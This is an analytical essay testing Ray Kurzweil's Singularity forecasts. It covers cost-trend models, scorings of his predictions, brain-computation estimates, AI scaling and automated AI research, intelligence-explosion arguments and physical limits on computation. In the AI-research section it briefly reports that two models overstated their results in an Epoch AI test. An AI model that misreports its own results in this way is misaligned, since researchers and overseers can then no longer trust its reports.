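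The difference would matter if production stopped growing. Under Moore's law, a cost that halves every two years would halve fifty times in the next century whatever happened to production. Under Wright's law, if annual output stayed at its present level, the first halving would take almost three years, the second nearly six and the third more than eleven, so costs would halve only about five times in the century. If Wright's law holds, Kurzweil's forecast therefore depends on production continuing to grow exponentially, but spending on chips cannot outgrow the economy for long.

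### How errors grow with time

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, turned Moore's law into a method that gives a margin of error along with each forecast. They treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the natural logarithm of the cost, μ is its average yearly change and n is a random shock. Shocks persist in this model, so if a shortage makes chips expensive this year, next year's forecast starts from the higher price instead of the old trend line.

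Suppose a forecaster estimates μ from the last m yearly changes and looks τ years ahead. If K is the typical size of a yearly shock, the average squared error is

K² × (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ inside the last bracket comes from the shocks that accumulate after the forecast is made. The term τ²/m comes from error in the estimated trend, since a slightly wrong rate puts the forecast further off each year. This term grows with the square of the horizon, so it dominates in long forecasts.

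Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, including crude oil and nuclear power, whose cost had risen. They then made 6,391 forecasts up to twenty years ahead, each based on only five yearly changes. The squared errors grew with the horizon roughly as the formula predicts, but were about twice as large as predicted, apparently because good and bad years come in runs. The model fitted well once the researchers allowed for this.

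The series closest to Kurzweil's subject is the cost of transistors, which covers 38 years. The cost fell by about 39 per cent a year, and K was 0.24. The next table shows the method applied to this series, using all the data and the correction for runs.

| Years ahead | Central forecast of improvement | 95 per cent range | Equivalent error in the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 150-fold | 16-fold to 1,400-fold | 4 or 5 years either way |
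| 20 | 22,000-fold | 630-fold to 770,000-fold | 7 years either way |
| 100 | 5 × 10^21 | 2 × 10^16 to 10^27 | 25 years either way |

The range is wide at twenty years, though it still rules out stagnation, and at a hundred years it covers nearly eleven orders of magnitude. The last column is much more favorable to Kurzweil because, when growth is fast, even an enormous error in quantity shifts the date only modestly. If the formula held for a century, he could miss the date by 25 years and still be right about the main outcome.

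But the formula has hardly any support at that distance. Farmer and Lafond's main test stopped at twenty years. They also checked horizons of up to 73 years and found little change, but every test beyond 34 years depends on the cost of milk in the United States, the only series in their data longer than forty years. That cost fell by about 2 per cent a year. None of the computing series allows a test beyond 32 years.

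The formula also assumes that the underlying rate never changes. Farmer and Lafond note that studies of computing over longer periods found accelerating growth, so Moore's law may be a reasonable approximation only for fifty years or less. On Nordhaus's figures, computing power per dollar was doubling about every 63 years before the Second World War. A forecaster who extended that trend from 1939 would have expected computing power per dollar to triple in a century, and would have missed the much faster growth that came with electronic computers. That break was in Kurzweil's favour, but a break in the other direction would make a forecast just as wrong. A physical limit would be such a break, and no amount of past price data would reveal it.

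The sample probably makes forecasting look a little too easy, because Farmer and Lafond used each technology's whole history to decide whether it was improving, which a forecaster at the time could not have done. Even so, progress tended to be slightly slower than predicted for forecasts more than eleven years ahead.

The method can also roughly test Kurzweil's computing curve. Based on the transistor figures, a forecast 25 years ahead has a margin of error of about sixtyfold in either direction, and his curve was too high by several times that. Bad luck is unlikely to explain the error, and a more likely cause is his assumption that the growth rate would keep rising, which the random walk does not include.

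### Kurzweil's marks for his own predictions

Kurzweil has also made many predictions in words, which test his judgement more broadly than a single curve does. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) lists some for 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. In 2010 Kurzweil graded his predictions for 2009 himself.

| Kurzweil's mark | Predictions for 2009 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 115 | 78% |
| Essentially correct | 12 | 8% |
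| Partially correct | 17 | 12% |
| Wrong | 3 | 2% |

The first two rows add up to 86 per cent, a figure his admirers still repeat. It appears in the full title of *Ray Kurzweil, The Man Who Predicted the Future*, a newsletter article that advertised an event with him in May 2026.

Kurzweil calls a prediction "essentially correct" if he expected it to come true within a year or a few years. He defends this by saying that his predictions were for decades, not single years, and that his critics had expected him to be wrong by decades or centuries. His example is a $20,000 bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a machine will pass the Turing test by 2029. Kurzweil argues that if one passes in 2033, he will lose the bet but his vision will have been essentially correct. This standard is reasonable for someone who wants to know roughly what is coming, but less reasonable for a theory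 that is supposed to give dates.

However, lateness explains only eight percentage points. The more doubtful marks are among the 115 predictions Kurzweil counted as fully correct. He had predicted that personal computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery, and his evidence included music players clipped to sleeves and a jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets. He had predicted that most portable computers would have no keyboard, and he counted cameras and music players as portable computers. He judged three-dimensional chips to be "commonly used" because image sensors contained them, although he also cited a forecast that chips with vertical connections would make up 6 per cent of the semiconductor market by 2015.

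### What the volunteers found

IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* had already found Kurzweil's predictions difficult to score. In 2013, for *Assessing Kurzweil*, the researcher Stuart Armstrong used volunteers to reduce the influence of any one judge. He divided Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and asked the volunteers to mark them on a five-point scale from true to false. Nine volunteers reported to him directly, and a second group worked through a website called Youtopia. In 2020 he repeated the exercise with 105 statements about 2019, and 34 people made 3,078 assessments.

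| Assessment | True or weakly true | Could not decide | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 list, nine volunteers | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| 2009 list, Youtopia | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| 2019 list, 34 volunteers | 24% | 10% | 65% |

The scores from the two groups that marked the 2009 list differ by 12 points, which gives some idea of how much the result depends on the judge. Kurzweil's own score of 78 per cent is at least 36 points higher than either, so ordinary disagreement between judges can't easily explain the gap.

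Some of the gap may still be unfair to him. Readers of *Assessing Kurzweil* pointed out that volunteers may not know about the newest products, and that a vague prediction can be read generously or harshly. Words like "common" mean different things to different people. The score also depends on how an assessor divides the text into predictions. If one technology fails to appear and three other predictions depend on it, Kurzweil may count one mistake where the volunteers count four. Dividing the text can also help him. He predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be conventional. One volunteer marked the first half false and the second half true, which gave Kurzweil credit for predicting conventional local roads.

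These percentages have no good baseline, because there is no obvious way to calculate how often a random prediction would come true. Armstrong still considered even 30 per cent much better than chance, because the predictions were often specific. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) judged the predictions surprisingly good but Kurzweil's own assessment of them very inaccurate. That seems fair for the 2009 list, but the 2019 list did clearly worse, with about half of the marks at the lowest grade.

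### Hardware, products and habits

The overall scores mix three kinds of prediction that fail for different reasons: what engineers can build, what companies will sell and what people will choose to do.

| Kind | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | A supercomputer reaches 20 petaflops by 2009 | IBM planned such a machine for 2012 |
| Hardware | Nanotube circuits are prevalent by 2019 | Silicon remained standard |
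| Product | Telephones that translate speech are commonly used by 2009 | The first popular apps appeared that year |
| Product | Calls routinely include three-dimensional images projected into the eyes by 2019 | All assessors marked it false |
| Habit | Most meetings and teaching take place remotely by 2019 | False in 2019, but true for a time in 2020 |
| Society | Privacy is still a major political issue in 2019 | Assessors rated it close to true |

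Kurzweil's hardware predictions were most accurate when he predicted a quantity. The 20-petaflop computer (20 quadrillion operations per second) arrived about three years later than he predicted, well within the error that Farmer and Lafond's method would allow. His predictions were less accurate when he named the technology that would produce the improvement, as with nanotubes. A trend in cost or speed does not show which technology will continue it.

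Products are also difficult to forecast, because something can be possible without being good enough to sell. All five of the 2019 statements that every assessor marked false concern virtual reality or lifelike communication at a distance. A shorter-range forecast failed in a similar way. In a 2005 talk that Marcott describes in *Prediction*, Kurzweil said that computers would disappear by 2010 because they would be small enough to embed in other things. Engineers made them small enough, but people bought smartphones, which they could hold and look at.

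When a prediction depends on people's habits, the technology may hardly matter. Remote meetings and lessons were practical years before 2019, but most people preferred to meet in person until the pandemic forced them apart. A forecaster with perfect knowledge of computing costs would still have got the date wrong. The prediction that the solar system will be filled depends on motivation as well as hardware, because someone would have to want to fill it and keep wanting to for a very long time.

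His predictions about software have held up better. One reader of *Assessing Kurzweil* noted in 2020 that speech recognition, live captions and machine translation had become good enough for everyday use only in the previous few years. The reader added that past trends in those fields would not have led anyone in 1999 to expect this. Kurzweil had also predicted that neural networks would be widely used, when few people took them seriously.

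Some readers have suggested that Kurzweil is usually right but ten years early. Alternatively, everything may take twice as long as he expects, in which case his 1999 predictions for 2019 will mostly come true around 2039. The lower score for 2019 doesn't show which is closer, and many of the predictions may never come true. A ten-year delay would move the Singularity from 2045 to 2055, while doubling the forty years from his 2005 book would move it to 2085. Computing power per dollar is on course for the later date, but his predictions about software have been more accurate, and the Singularity depends on both.

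## Does more computation bring more intelligence?

Kurzweil calculated the date of 2045 from hardware alone, although the Singularity also depends on software. He compared the computing power that the world would buy in a year with that of all human brains. This comparison matters only if machines can turn computation into intelligence about as well as brains do. In 2005, he expected researchers to learn how to build such machines by studying the brain. Instead, they have built capable AI by training large networks on data, and these systems are much better evidence for the premise than any available in 2005.

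### How Kurzweil arrived at 2045

AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the calculation in the 2005 book. Kurzweil assumed that one human brain performs 10^16 calculations per second (cps), so ten billion brains perform 10^26. He expected yearly spending on computation to rise from about $100 billion to $1 trillion by 2030, enough for a billion purchases of $1,000 each. The total computing capacity this buys depends on how much each $1,000 provides.

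| | Early 2030s | Mid-2040s |
|---|---|---|
| cps per $1,000 | 10^17 | 10^26 |
| Yearly spending | $10^12 | $10^12 |
| New cps each year | 10^26 | 10^35 |
| Compared with all human brains | equal | a billion times as much |

Kurzweil did not date the Singularity to the early 2030s, because he thought matching humanity's capacity would not yet expand intelligence profoundly enough.

The two columns don't fit his own curve very well. For $1,000 to buy a billion times as much computing after about thirteen years, the amount would have to double every five months, but his formula has it doubling every eight to ten months in that period. If the formula's value for 2045, 10^24.4 cps, is used instead, that year's new machines would have about 25 million times the capacity of all human brains, and the ratio would reach a billion around 2049.

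Kurzweil compares the capacity of the machines built in one year with that of all living brains. AI Impacts objects that he should also count machines from earlier years, but accepts that this makes little difference. If production doubles every year, all the earlier machines together have about as much capacity as the latest year's, so including them brings the date forward by only about a year.

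The billionfold threshold is a bigger problem. AI Impacts finds it unclear why the events of the early 2030s would not already be profoundly disruptive, and suggests that the threshold makes more sense as the latest point by which disruption should have happened. With a budget of a trillion dollars a year, machines match humanity in 2026 under Kurzweil's formula and exceed it a billionfold 23 years later, so he could have defended almost any date in between by choosing a different threshold.

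Actual hardware is well behind both columns. The AI chips that companies bought in 2025 had the capacity of at most seven million brains, using Kurzweil's figure of 10^16 cps per brain. If the world spends a trillion dollars a year on such chips and they keep improving at the recent rate of 49 per cent a year, the chips produced in a single year will match the capacity of all human brains around 2040 and reach a billion times that capacity in the early 2090s.

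### How much computing a brain does

Kurzweil estimated the computing power needed to match the human brain by scaling up from small regions that researchers had learned to imitate. Moravec calculated that matching the retina's detection of edges and motion would take a billion computer instructions per second. The whole brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as the part of the retina that does this, which gives roughly 10^14 instructions per second. Lloyd Watts, who builds software models of hearing, needed 10^11 calculations per second (cps) to locate sounds as well as a person does. The regions that do this contain at least a thousandth of the brain's neurons, so the total again comes to about 10^14 cps. A simulation of part of the cerebellum at the University of Texas gave an estimate of 10^15 cps for the whole brain. Kurzweil used 10^16 cps to be conservative.

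Merkle (1989), in *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*, reached a similar range by an independent method. The brain has about 10 watts available for useful signalling, and moving a nerve impulse one millimetre takes about 5 × 10^-15 joules, so its impulses can travel a combined distance of at most 2 × 10^15 millimetres per second. If a signal passes about one synapse, or connection between neurons, per millimetre, the brain performs at most about 2 × 10^15 synapse operations per second. Merkle also multiplied the number of synapses by their average firing rate, which gave 10^16, and scaled up an estimate for the retina, which gave 10^12 to 10^14. He settled on 10^13 to 10^16 operations per second.

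In *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Kurzweil lowered his estimate to about 10^14, close to his original figures. The table shows how much the choice of estimate matters if the price-performance of AI chips, counted in 4-bit operations, keeps growing by 49 per cent a year.

| One brain (cps) | Basis | $1,000 buys it |
|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | Moravec's retina; Kurzweil in 2024 | by 2025 |
| 10^15 | Cerebellum simulation; roughly Merkle's energy limit | about 2028 |
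| 10^16 | Kurzweil in 2005; Merkle's count of synapses | about 2034 |
| 10^19 | Kurzweil's figure for simulating neurons in detail | about 2051 |

Kurzweil's forecast that $1,000 would buy a brain's capacity in 2023 was nearly right only by the lower estimate, and he had used the higher one to make it. The last row applies to copying a particular person's memories and personality, which he thought would require far more detail than building a machine of equal ability.

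In 2005 Kurzweil said that even a thousandfold error would delay the Singularity by only about eight years. At the recent pace of improvement, the same error would delay it by about seventeen years.

These figures estimate how much processing a brain does, but the same amount of processing can produce very different levels of ability. At 10^16 cps, a brain performs about 10^25 operations in thirty years. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations. That is about twice the brain's thirty-year total, or about 200 times the total if the 2024 estimate is right. GPT-4 knew more facts than any person, but it was much worse than an educated adult at long tasks and many kinds of reasoning.

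### Where the software was supposed to come from

Kurzweil expected the software of intelligence to arrive in 2029, about a decade after affordable hardware. He thought researchers would obtain it mainly by reverse-engineering the brain, which meant working out the methods of each region and rebuilding them in software. He again based this on exponential trends. The resolution of brain scanners and the amount of data from them were doubling every year, and he expected working models to follow closely. In the 2002 talk, he called it "rather conservative" to expect a model of the brain's principles of operation within 25 years, or by 2027.

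Kurzweil argued that the job was manageable. The human genome contains about 800 million bytes of information, which compression reduces to about 23 million, less than Microsoft Word took up at the time. He reasoned that the brain's initial design cannot be more complex than the genome that sets it. An adult brain holds millions of times more information, but he attributed the difference to wiring that starts out largely random and organises itself through learning.

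The argument is right about the size of the design, but a small design isn't necessarily easy to understand. A short program can behave in ways that take years to work out. The genome also operates inside a living cell, and the 23 million bytes do not describe that cell's machinery.

Paul Allen, who co-founded Microsoft, and Mark Greaves attacked the plan in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, a 2011 article in MIT Technology Review. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* divides their argument by three ways of getting the software: understanding the brain, duplicating it, or building something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves considered all three unlikely by 2045. They said brain science advances irregularly, through unpredictable discoveries. It also faces what they called the "complexity brake": the more scientists learn about a natural system, the more specialised knowledge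 and complicated theories they need to go further. Better scanners would not remove the brake, because a detailed picture of a brain does not show how its parts behave. They thought the brake applied to AI research too.

In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen seemed not to have read the 2005 book and had cited only the 2001 essay. The book does contain an answer, which is that engineers can reproduce what an organ does without copying every part of it. Kurzweil's example was a device that regulates insulin without simulating each cell of the pancreas. Much of the brain is also repetitive. The cerebellum repeats one basic wiring pattern billions of times, so understanding that pattern covers a large part of the brain. This answer is reasonable for the cerebellum but less so for abstract reasoning, because nobody can specify what reasoning does as precisely as what a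 pancreas does.

AI Impacts concluded that the dispute was unresolved because neither side could measure whether brain science was progressing fast enough. It then became much less important because AI developed in a different way.

### Training instead of copying

Today's AI systems are neural networks, made of simple units with adjustable connections. To train a language model, engineers have the network predict the next word in a text, then adjust the connections slightly so that the correct word becomes more likely. They repeat this over trillions of words. Later training rewards the model for useful answers or for solving problems that software can check. Engineers can do all this without knowing how a brain, or even the finished network, understands a sentence.

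The idea of artificial neurons came from biology, but detailed brain scans contributed little to these systems, and neuroscientists still have no working model of the whole brain. Allen and Greaves may therefore have been right about brain science. But they also dismissed the third way, building something equivalent from scratch, which is the one that worked. Kurzweil predicted roughly when the software would arrive, though he was wrong about how. His genome argument fits the outcome quite well, because a modern network has a fairly short design and gets nearly all its information from learning.

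This change strengthens the link between computation and intelligence. Training uses computation directly, so more computation gives a better model even when the basic method stays the same. If progress had depended on understanding the brain, hardware could have become thousands of times cheaper without making machines any more intelligent.

### The bet on 2029

Under Kurzweil's bet with Mitch Kapor, recorded on the website Long Bets in 2002, judges will decide whether his date for human-level AI was right. Three judges each interview three people and one machine by text, spending two hours on each candidate. To pass, the machine must convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank the candidates by how human they seem, and the machine must rank at least as high as two of the three people. Kapor argued that human intelligence depends on having a body, emotions and experience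 of the world, which a machine could not acquire by reading.

The bet runs until the end of 2029, and nobody has announced a pass under its rules. Machines have already passed easier versions of the test. For *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had people chat for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time and then say which was which. The participants picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73 per cent of the time when the researchers had told it to adopt a particular persona. Two hours with a determined judge is a much harder test, but this result counts against Kapor's argument because the model had learned to converse mostly from text.

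The bet has also become a less useful measure of human-level AI. To win it, a machine would have to hide how much faster it is than people and how much more it knows. A machine that could do most of a scientist's work might still fail because of an odd habit of speech.

### What additional computation has bought

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) found that a language model's prediction error falls as a power of the computation used to train it, with an exponent of about 0.05. Ten times as much computation cuts the error by about 11 per cent, and halving the error takes about a million times as much.

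Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, collects results from several fields. Computing power for chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling grew exponentially, but performance improved only linearly, which looks like a very poor return. Thorstad, a philosopher, also points out that the number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022. If intelligence grew in proportion to hardware, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent over that period.

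Whether an improvement counts as linear or exponential depends on the scale. Chess ratings, for example, are logarithmic, so each additional 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against the same opponent by ten. A program whose rating rises linearly is therefore improving its odds exponentially. Walsh (2016) makes the same point against believers in the Singularity in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, since exponential growth in intelligence becomes linear on a logarithmic scale. Intelligence has no natural unit, so measuring the work a machine can do is more informative.

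METR's time horizon is one such measure, because it is expressed in hours of human work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that it has doubled every four to seven months. The computation used to train the largest language models has grown fivefold a year, doubling about every five months, so the length of task that AI can complete has grown roughly in proportion to training computation. Better training methods account for part of the horizon's growth, and much of the extra computation came from bigger budgets, so the horizon could grow more slowly once spending does. Even so, exponential growth in computation has produced exponential growth in something useful, contrary to Thorstad's pattern.

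The mathematical results of 2026 show what large amounts of computation can do with a capable model. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. About 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours (*Why would you ruin your career?*, Live Science, September 2026), which is 880,000 hours of work, or about a century for one agent working without a break. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster disputes OpenAI's credit for the method. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, followed in November. Ten thousand copies of GPT-4 could not have solved the Navier–Stokes problem in any number of hours, so the extra computation helped only because the model was already good enough.

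Another result weakens one of Walsh's arguments. He wrote that exponentially faster computers would still be no match for problems whose difficulty grows faster than exponentially, and that many problems would limit even a superhuman machine. This remains true of problems that no program can solve, but for others, better ideas can sometimes achieve what faster hardware could not. In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that a standard logic problem called 3-SAT requires exponential time. Anthropic (2026) says in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* that its model found the core of the faster method without human input.

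Mathematics suits AI unusually well because software can check a proof and the model can learn from the result. Progress in mathematics therefore doesn't reliably predict progress in fields where good answers are hard to recognise or experiments are slow.

### Can AI do AI research?

AI research matters more to Kurzweil's timetable than other fields do, because machines that improve AI would speed up their own improvement. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. These are the company's own figures, and AI's share of code is easier to measure than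 its contribution to research ideas.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a fixed coding agent did the programming, so the test measured judgement about what to try. Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task among 24 human experts. This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

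In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI set two models the harder task of inventing a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen, and gave them thousands of dollars' worth of experiments to do it. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew about the method, so the test cannot show whether they could have invented it.

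Together, the tests suggest that AI is better at choosing the next experiment within a problem than at finding a new approach. The first skill alone can speed up research a great deal. But if most progress comes from new approaches, people will remain the bottleneck until machines can find them too.

### The case for diminishing returns

In 2016 Walsh expected machines to surpass people within 30 or 40 years, but he did not expect runaway growth in their intelligence to follow. He argued that speed is not enough, since a dog that thinks faster still can't play chess. He also distinguished between doing a task well and improving one's ability to do it. Deep learning had made computers much better at recognising speech, but people had worked out every improvement to deep learning itself.

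The second argument was sound in 2016, but it is much weaker now that AI writes most of the code at leading AI companies and chooses experiments efficiently. Epoch AI's result shows that some of the gap remains.

Walsh's simplest argument is that a machine could improve itself forever without its intelligence ever passing a fixed limit. Suppose it starts with an intelligence of 1 and its first improvement adds 0.5. If each later improvement is half as large as the one before, the total never exceeds 2. If each is nine tenths as large, the total never exceeds 6. If the improvements stay the same size, there is no limit, and if each is larger than the last by a fixed percentage, growth is exponential. Self-improvement alone therefore does not guarantee an intelligence explosion, and we need evidence to know which case applies.

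Thorstad argues that the burden of proof lies with those who expect an intelligence explosion. He considers it an extraordinary claim, needing extraordinary evidence, that intelligence will keep growing at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude beyond the human level. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish are caught first. Machines that replace human researchers would be better anglers, but the remaining fish would still be hard to catch. Even a slight decline in research productivity becomes large over many rounds of self-improvement.

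The philosopher David Chalmers gave a common argument for an intelligence explosion, which assumes that greater intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His evidence was that Alan Turing, who was somewhat more capable than the average person, helped to design the computer, while the average person did not. Thorstad replies that this is a single example from the beginning of the field, when the easiest discoveries were still available. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was, yet unable to design a computer. The objection is convincing, though it leaves open whether better evidence exists.

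### Whether researchers can multiply faster than problems get harder

Harder problems do not necessarily slow progress, because the supply of researchers may grow faster than the difficulty. Economists compare the two using a number called r, the returns to research effort. If AI does all the research, r is the number of times the effective AI workforce doubles when the total amount of research doubles. Progress then speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. An r above 1 corresponds to a p above 1 in the equations for technological feedback.

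Chan and colleagues cite Ho and Whitfill's estimates of r for three areas of AI research, which range from 1.2 to 1.9. If r stayed at that level and nothing else held research back, progress would be ten times faster than today within about a year and a half of full automation. These estimates are the most direct answer to Thorstad because they already include the growing difficulty of finding ideas. But they come from limited data and from a period when people did most of the research.

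The calculation also treats having more researchers as equivalent to having better ones. *Rebooting the singularity* (2025), which Tom Davidson co-wrote, defends the idea of an intelligence explosion. In a discussion of it, a commenter objected that running two AI systems is not like hiring two researchers, because the systems are identical, whereas each person brings new ideas and training. The other co-author replied that a laboratory that could copy its best employee, an imaginary researcher called Ava, would not have to hire less and less talented people, and that the copies could learn different things after their creation. The commenter agreed that a few copies of Ava would help about as much as expected, but predicted that a company made up only of Avas would entrench her blind spots and suffer from groupthink.

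Tadepalli's model separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of work it gets from each unit of computing power. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people become a bottleneck. If only capability improves, a fixed stock of computers has to cover more tasks. An intelligence explosion from software alone therefore requires returns above 1 for both.

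| | Central estimate of returns | 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 |
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Both central estimates are above 1, but the one for efficiency is only just above it. An explosion occurred in 49 per cent of Tadepalli's simulations, which is close to even odds, so the model is useful mainly for showing which measurement matters. Existing measurements of efficiency differ by a factor of ten, and better ones would resolve almost half the uncertainty.

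Tadepalli leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments, which could be the tightest limit. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) finds that an explosion is possible only if more thinking can readily substitute for more experiments. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that thinking cannot readily substitute for experiments if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. If small experiments can show what will work at a large scale, the limit is much looser. Training also takes time, with some runs lasting three months or more.

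Experiments outside computers are slower still. In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) simulated researchers who choose which hypothesis to test next. A researcher's intelligence was the probability of deliberately picking the best available hypothesis instead of choosing at random. A researcher with a score of 0.9 could make discoveries at most nine times as fast as one with a score of 0.1. Even a researcher who always picked the best hypothesis took about 95 times as long when each test took 100 times as long.

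This result depends partly on the assumptions. Luuk's agents cannot invent quicker tests or run many at once, as a highly intelligent machine presumably would. But choosing tests better can only eliminate the wasted ones, and the necessary ones still take time. This limit affects Kurzweil's later premises more than his date for human-level AI, because factories for the solar system cannot be developed entirely inside a computer.

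### How soon machines could match people

Forecasters still disagree about the timing, though the range now includes Kurzweil's dates. Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on 13 November 2026, Patel instead expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because it advanced so fast in mathematics. That date is close to Kurzweil's 2029, although matching the best experts in every field is a much higher standard than passing for a person in conversation.

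The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion that Patel published later that month, Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040, which would leave only five of the sixteen years of improvement that Kurzweil placed between human-level AI and the Singularity.

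In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan question how much those dates matter. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously, but they think people and organisations will set the pace at which AI changes the world. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, which is consistent with its success in mathematics and its failure to invent a new training method. If they are right, machines could match human experts around 2029, and people without enhancement could still follow what is happening in the world in 2045.

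## How much computation matter can support

The past growth of computing does not show where its limit is, so Kurzweil has to derive the limit from physics. In the 2005 book, he writes that a kilogram of matter could perform about 10^42 calculations per second (cps) as a "cold" computer, one that gives off little heat, and that the absolute limit is about 5 × 10^50 cps. At 10^16 cps per brain, even the lower figure is ten thousand trillion times the capacity of all human brains combined.

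The higher figure follows from a theorem in quantum mechanics, but a machine that reached it would be as hot as a nuclear explosion. The lower figure matters more because Kurzweil expects ordinary matter to reach it, and it is probably at least a hundred times too high. Even after that correction, the limit is far above what today's chips achieve. Heat is the harder problem, because a computer could achieve most of that improvement only if it erased almost no information.

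### Energy limits speed

A machine computes by changing between clearly distinguishable states, as when a bit changes from 0 to 1. Quantum mechanics sets a minimum time for each such change. Physicists already had a minimum that depends on how widely a system's energy is spread. In *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, Margolus and Levitin proved one that depends only on the system's average energy, E, measured from its lowest possible energy.

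A quantum system can occupy several energy levels at once. Each level behaves like a clock hand that turns at a rate equal to the level's energy divided by Planck's constant, h (6.63 × 10^-34 joule-seconds). All the hands start out pointing the same way. The system becomes fully distinguishable from its starting state when the hands cancel out, meaning that their average position, weighted by each level's share, is zero.

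A quantum system can have equal weight on two levels with energies of zero and 2E. The phase of the first level stays fixed, while the phase of the second turns 2E/h times per second. The two levels' contributions to the overlap with the starting state cancel when the second phase has made half a turn, which takes h/(4E) seconds.

No other mixture with the same average energy can do it faster. The proof uses the fact that, for any x that is not negative,

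cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x)

Let x be the angle through which a hand has turned after time t, and average both sides over all the hands. The average angle is 2πEt/h. When the hands cancel, the average cosine and the average sine are both zero, which leaves 0 ≥ 1 − 4Et/h. So t must be at least h/4E, which equals πħ/2E, where ħ is h/2π.

Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, counted each such change as one logical operation, so a machine with energy E can perform at most

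2E/(πħ) operations per second

Lloyd then assumed the machine could use all the energy in a kilogram of matter, which is 9.0 × 10^16 joules by Einstein's formula E = mc². This gives a limit of 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. Dividing the machine into more parts doesn't change this limit, because a million logic gates that share the energy equally each run a million times more slowly than one gate that has all of it.

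Strictly, this is the rate for flipping back and forth between two states. Margolus and Levitin show that a machine that keeps moving to new states takes twice as long per step, which limits a kilogram to 2.7 × 10^50 steps per second. Kurzweil's book also gives the formula as πE/h instead of 4E/h, but neither difference matters much at this scale.

Ordinary computers are so much slower than physics allows because they use billions of electrons to represent one bit and because nearly all their energy remains in the form of mass. In *How Fast, How Small, and How Powerful?*, Lloyd (2001) calls keeping the energy in that form a safety feature, because releasing all the energy in a kilogram of matter would destroy Boston.

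### Entropy limits memory

A set of m switches has 2^m settings and can store m bits. Similarly, any object with W distinguishable states can store log2 W bits. Physicists measure the number of states by entropy, S = k ln W, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin), so an object can store at most S/(k ln 2) bits.

To find the most information a kilogram of matter in a one-litre box could store, Lloyd imagined that all the matter had turned into radiation, because the same energy can be arranged in many more ways as radiation. The radiation would have a temperature of about 590 million kelvin and an entropy of 2.0 × 10^8 joules per kelvin. Dividing the entropy by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, gives 2.1 × 10^31 bits. The answer hardly depends on unknown physics, because even 10,000 times as many kinds of particle would raise it only tenfold.

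A computer's volume limits its memory but not its speed. If the kilogram of matter collapsed into a black hole, it could in theory work just as fast, but it would hold only 4 × 10^16 bits and would evaporate in about 10^-19 seconds. Nobody knows whether a black hole could compute. In the litre-sized machine, each bit could flip more than 10^19 times per second. That is several billion flips in the time light takes to cross the machine, so its parts would have to work mostly independently.

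In *Computational capacity of the universe*, Lloyd also applied both rules to the part of the universe whose light has had time to reach Earth. He found that its matter can have performed at most 10^120 operations on 10^90 bits since the Big Bang. Kurzweil's 2005 book also gives 10^90 for the universe, but as calculations per second rather than bits of memory. Lloyd's maximum speed is much higher, since 10^120 operations in roughly ten billion years is more than 10^102 per second.

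### Why erasing information produces heat

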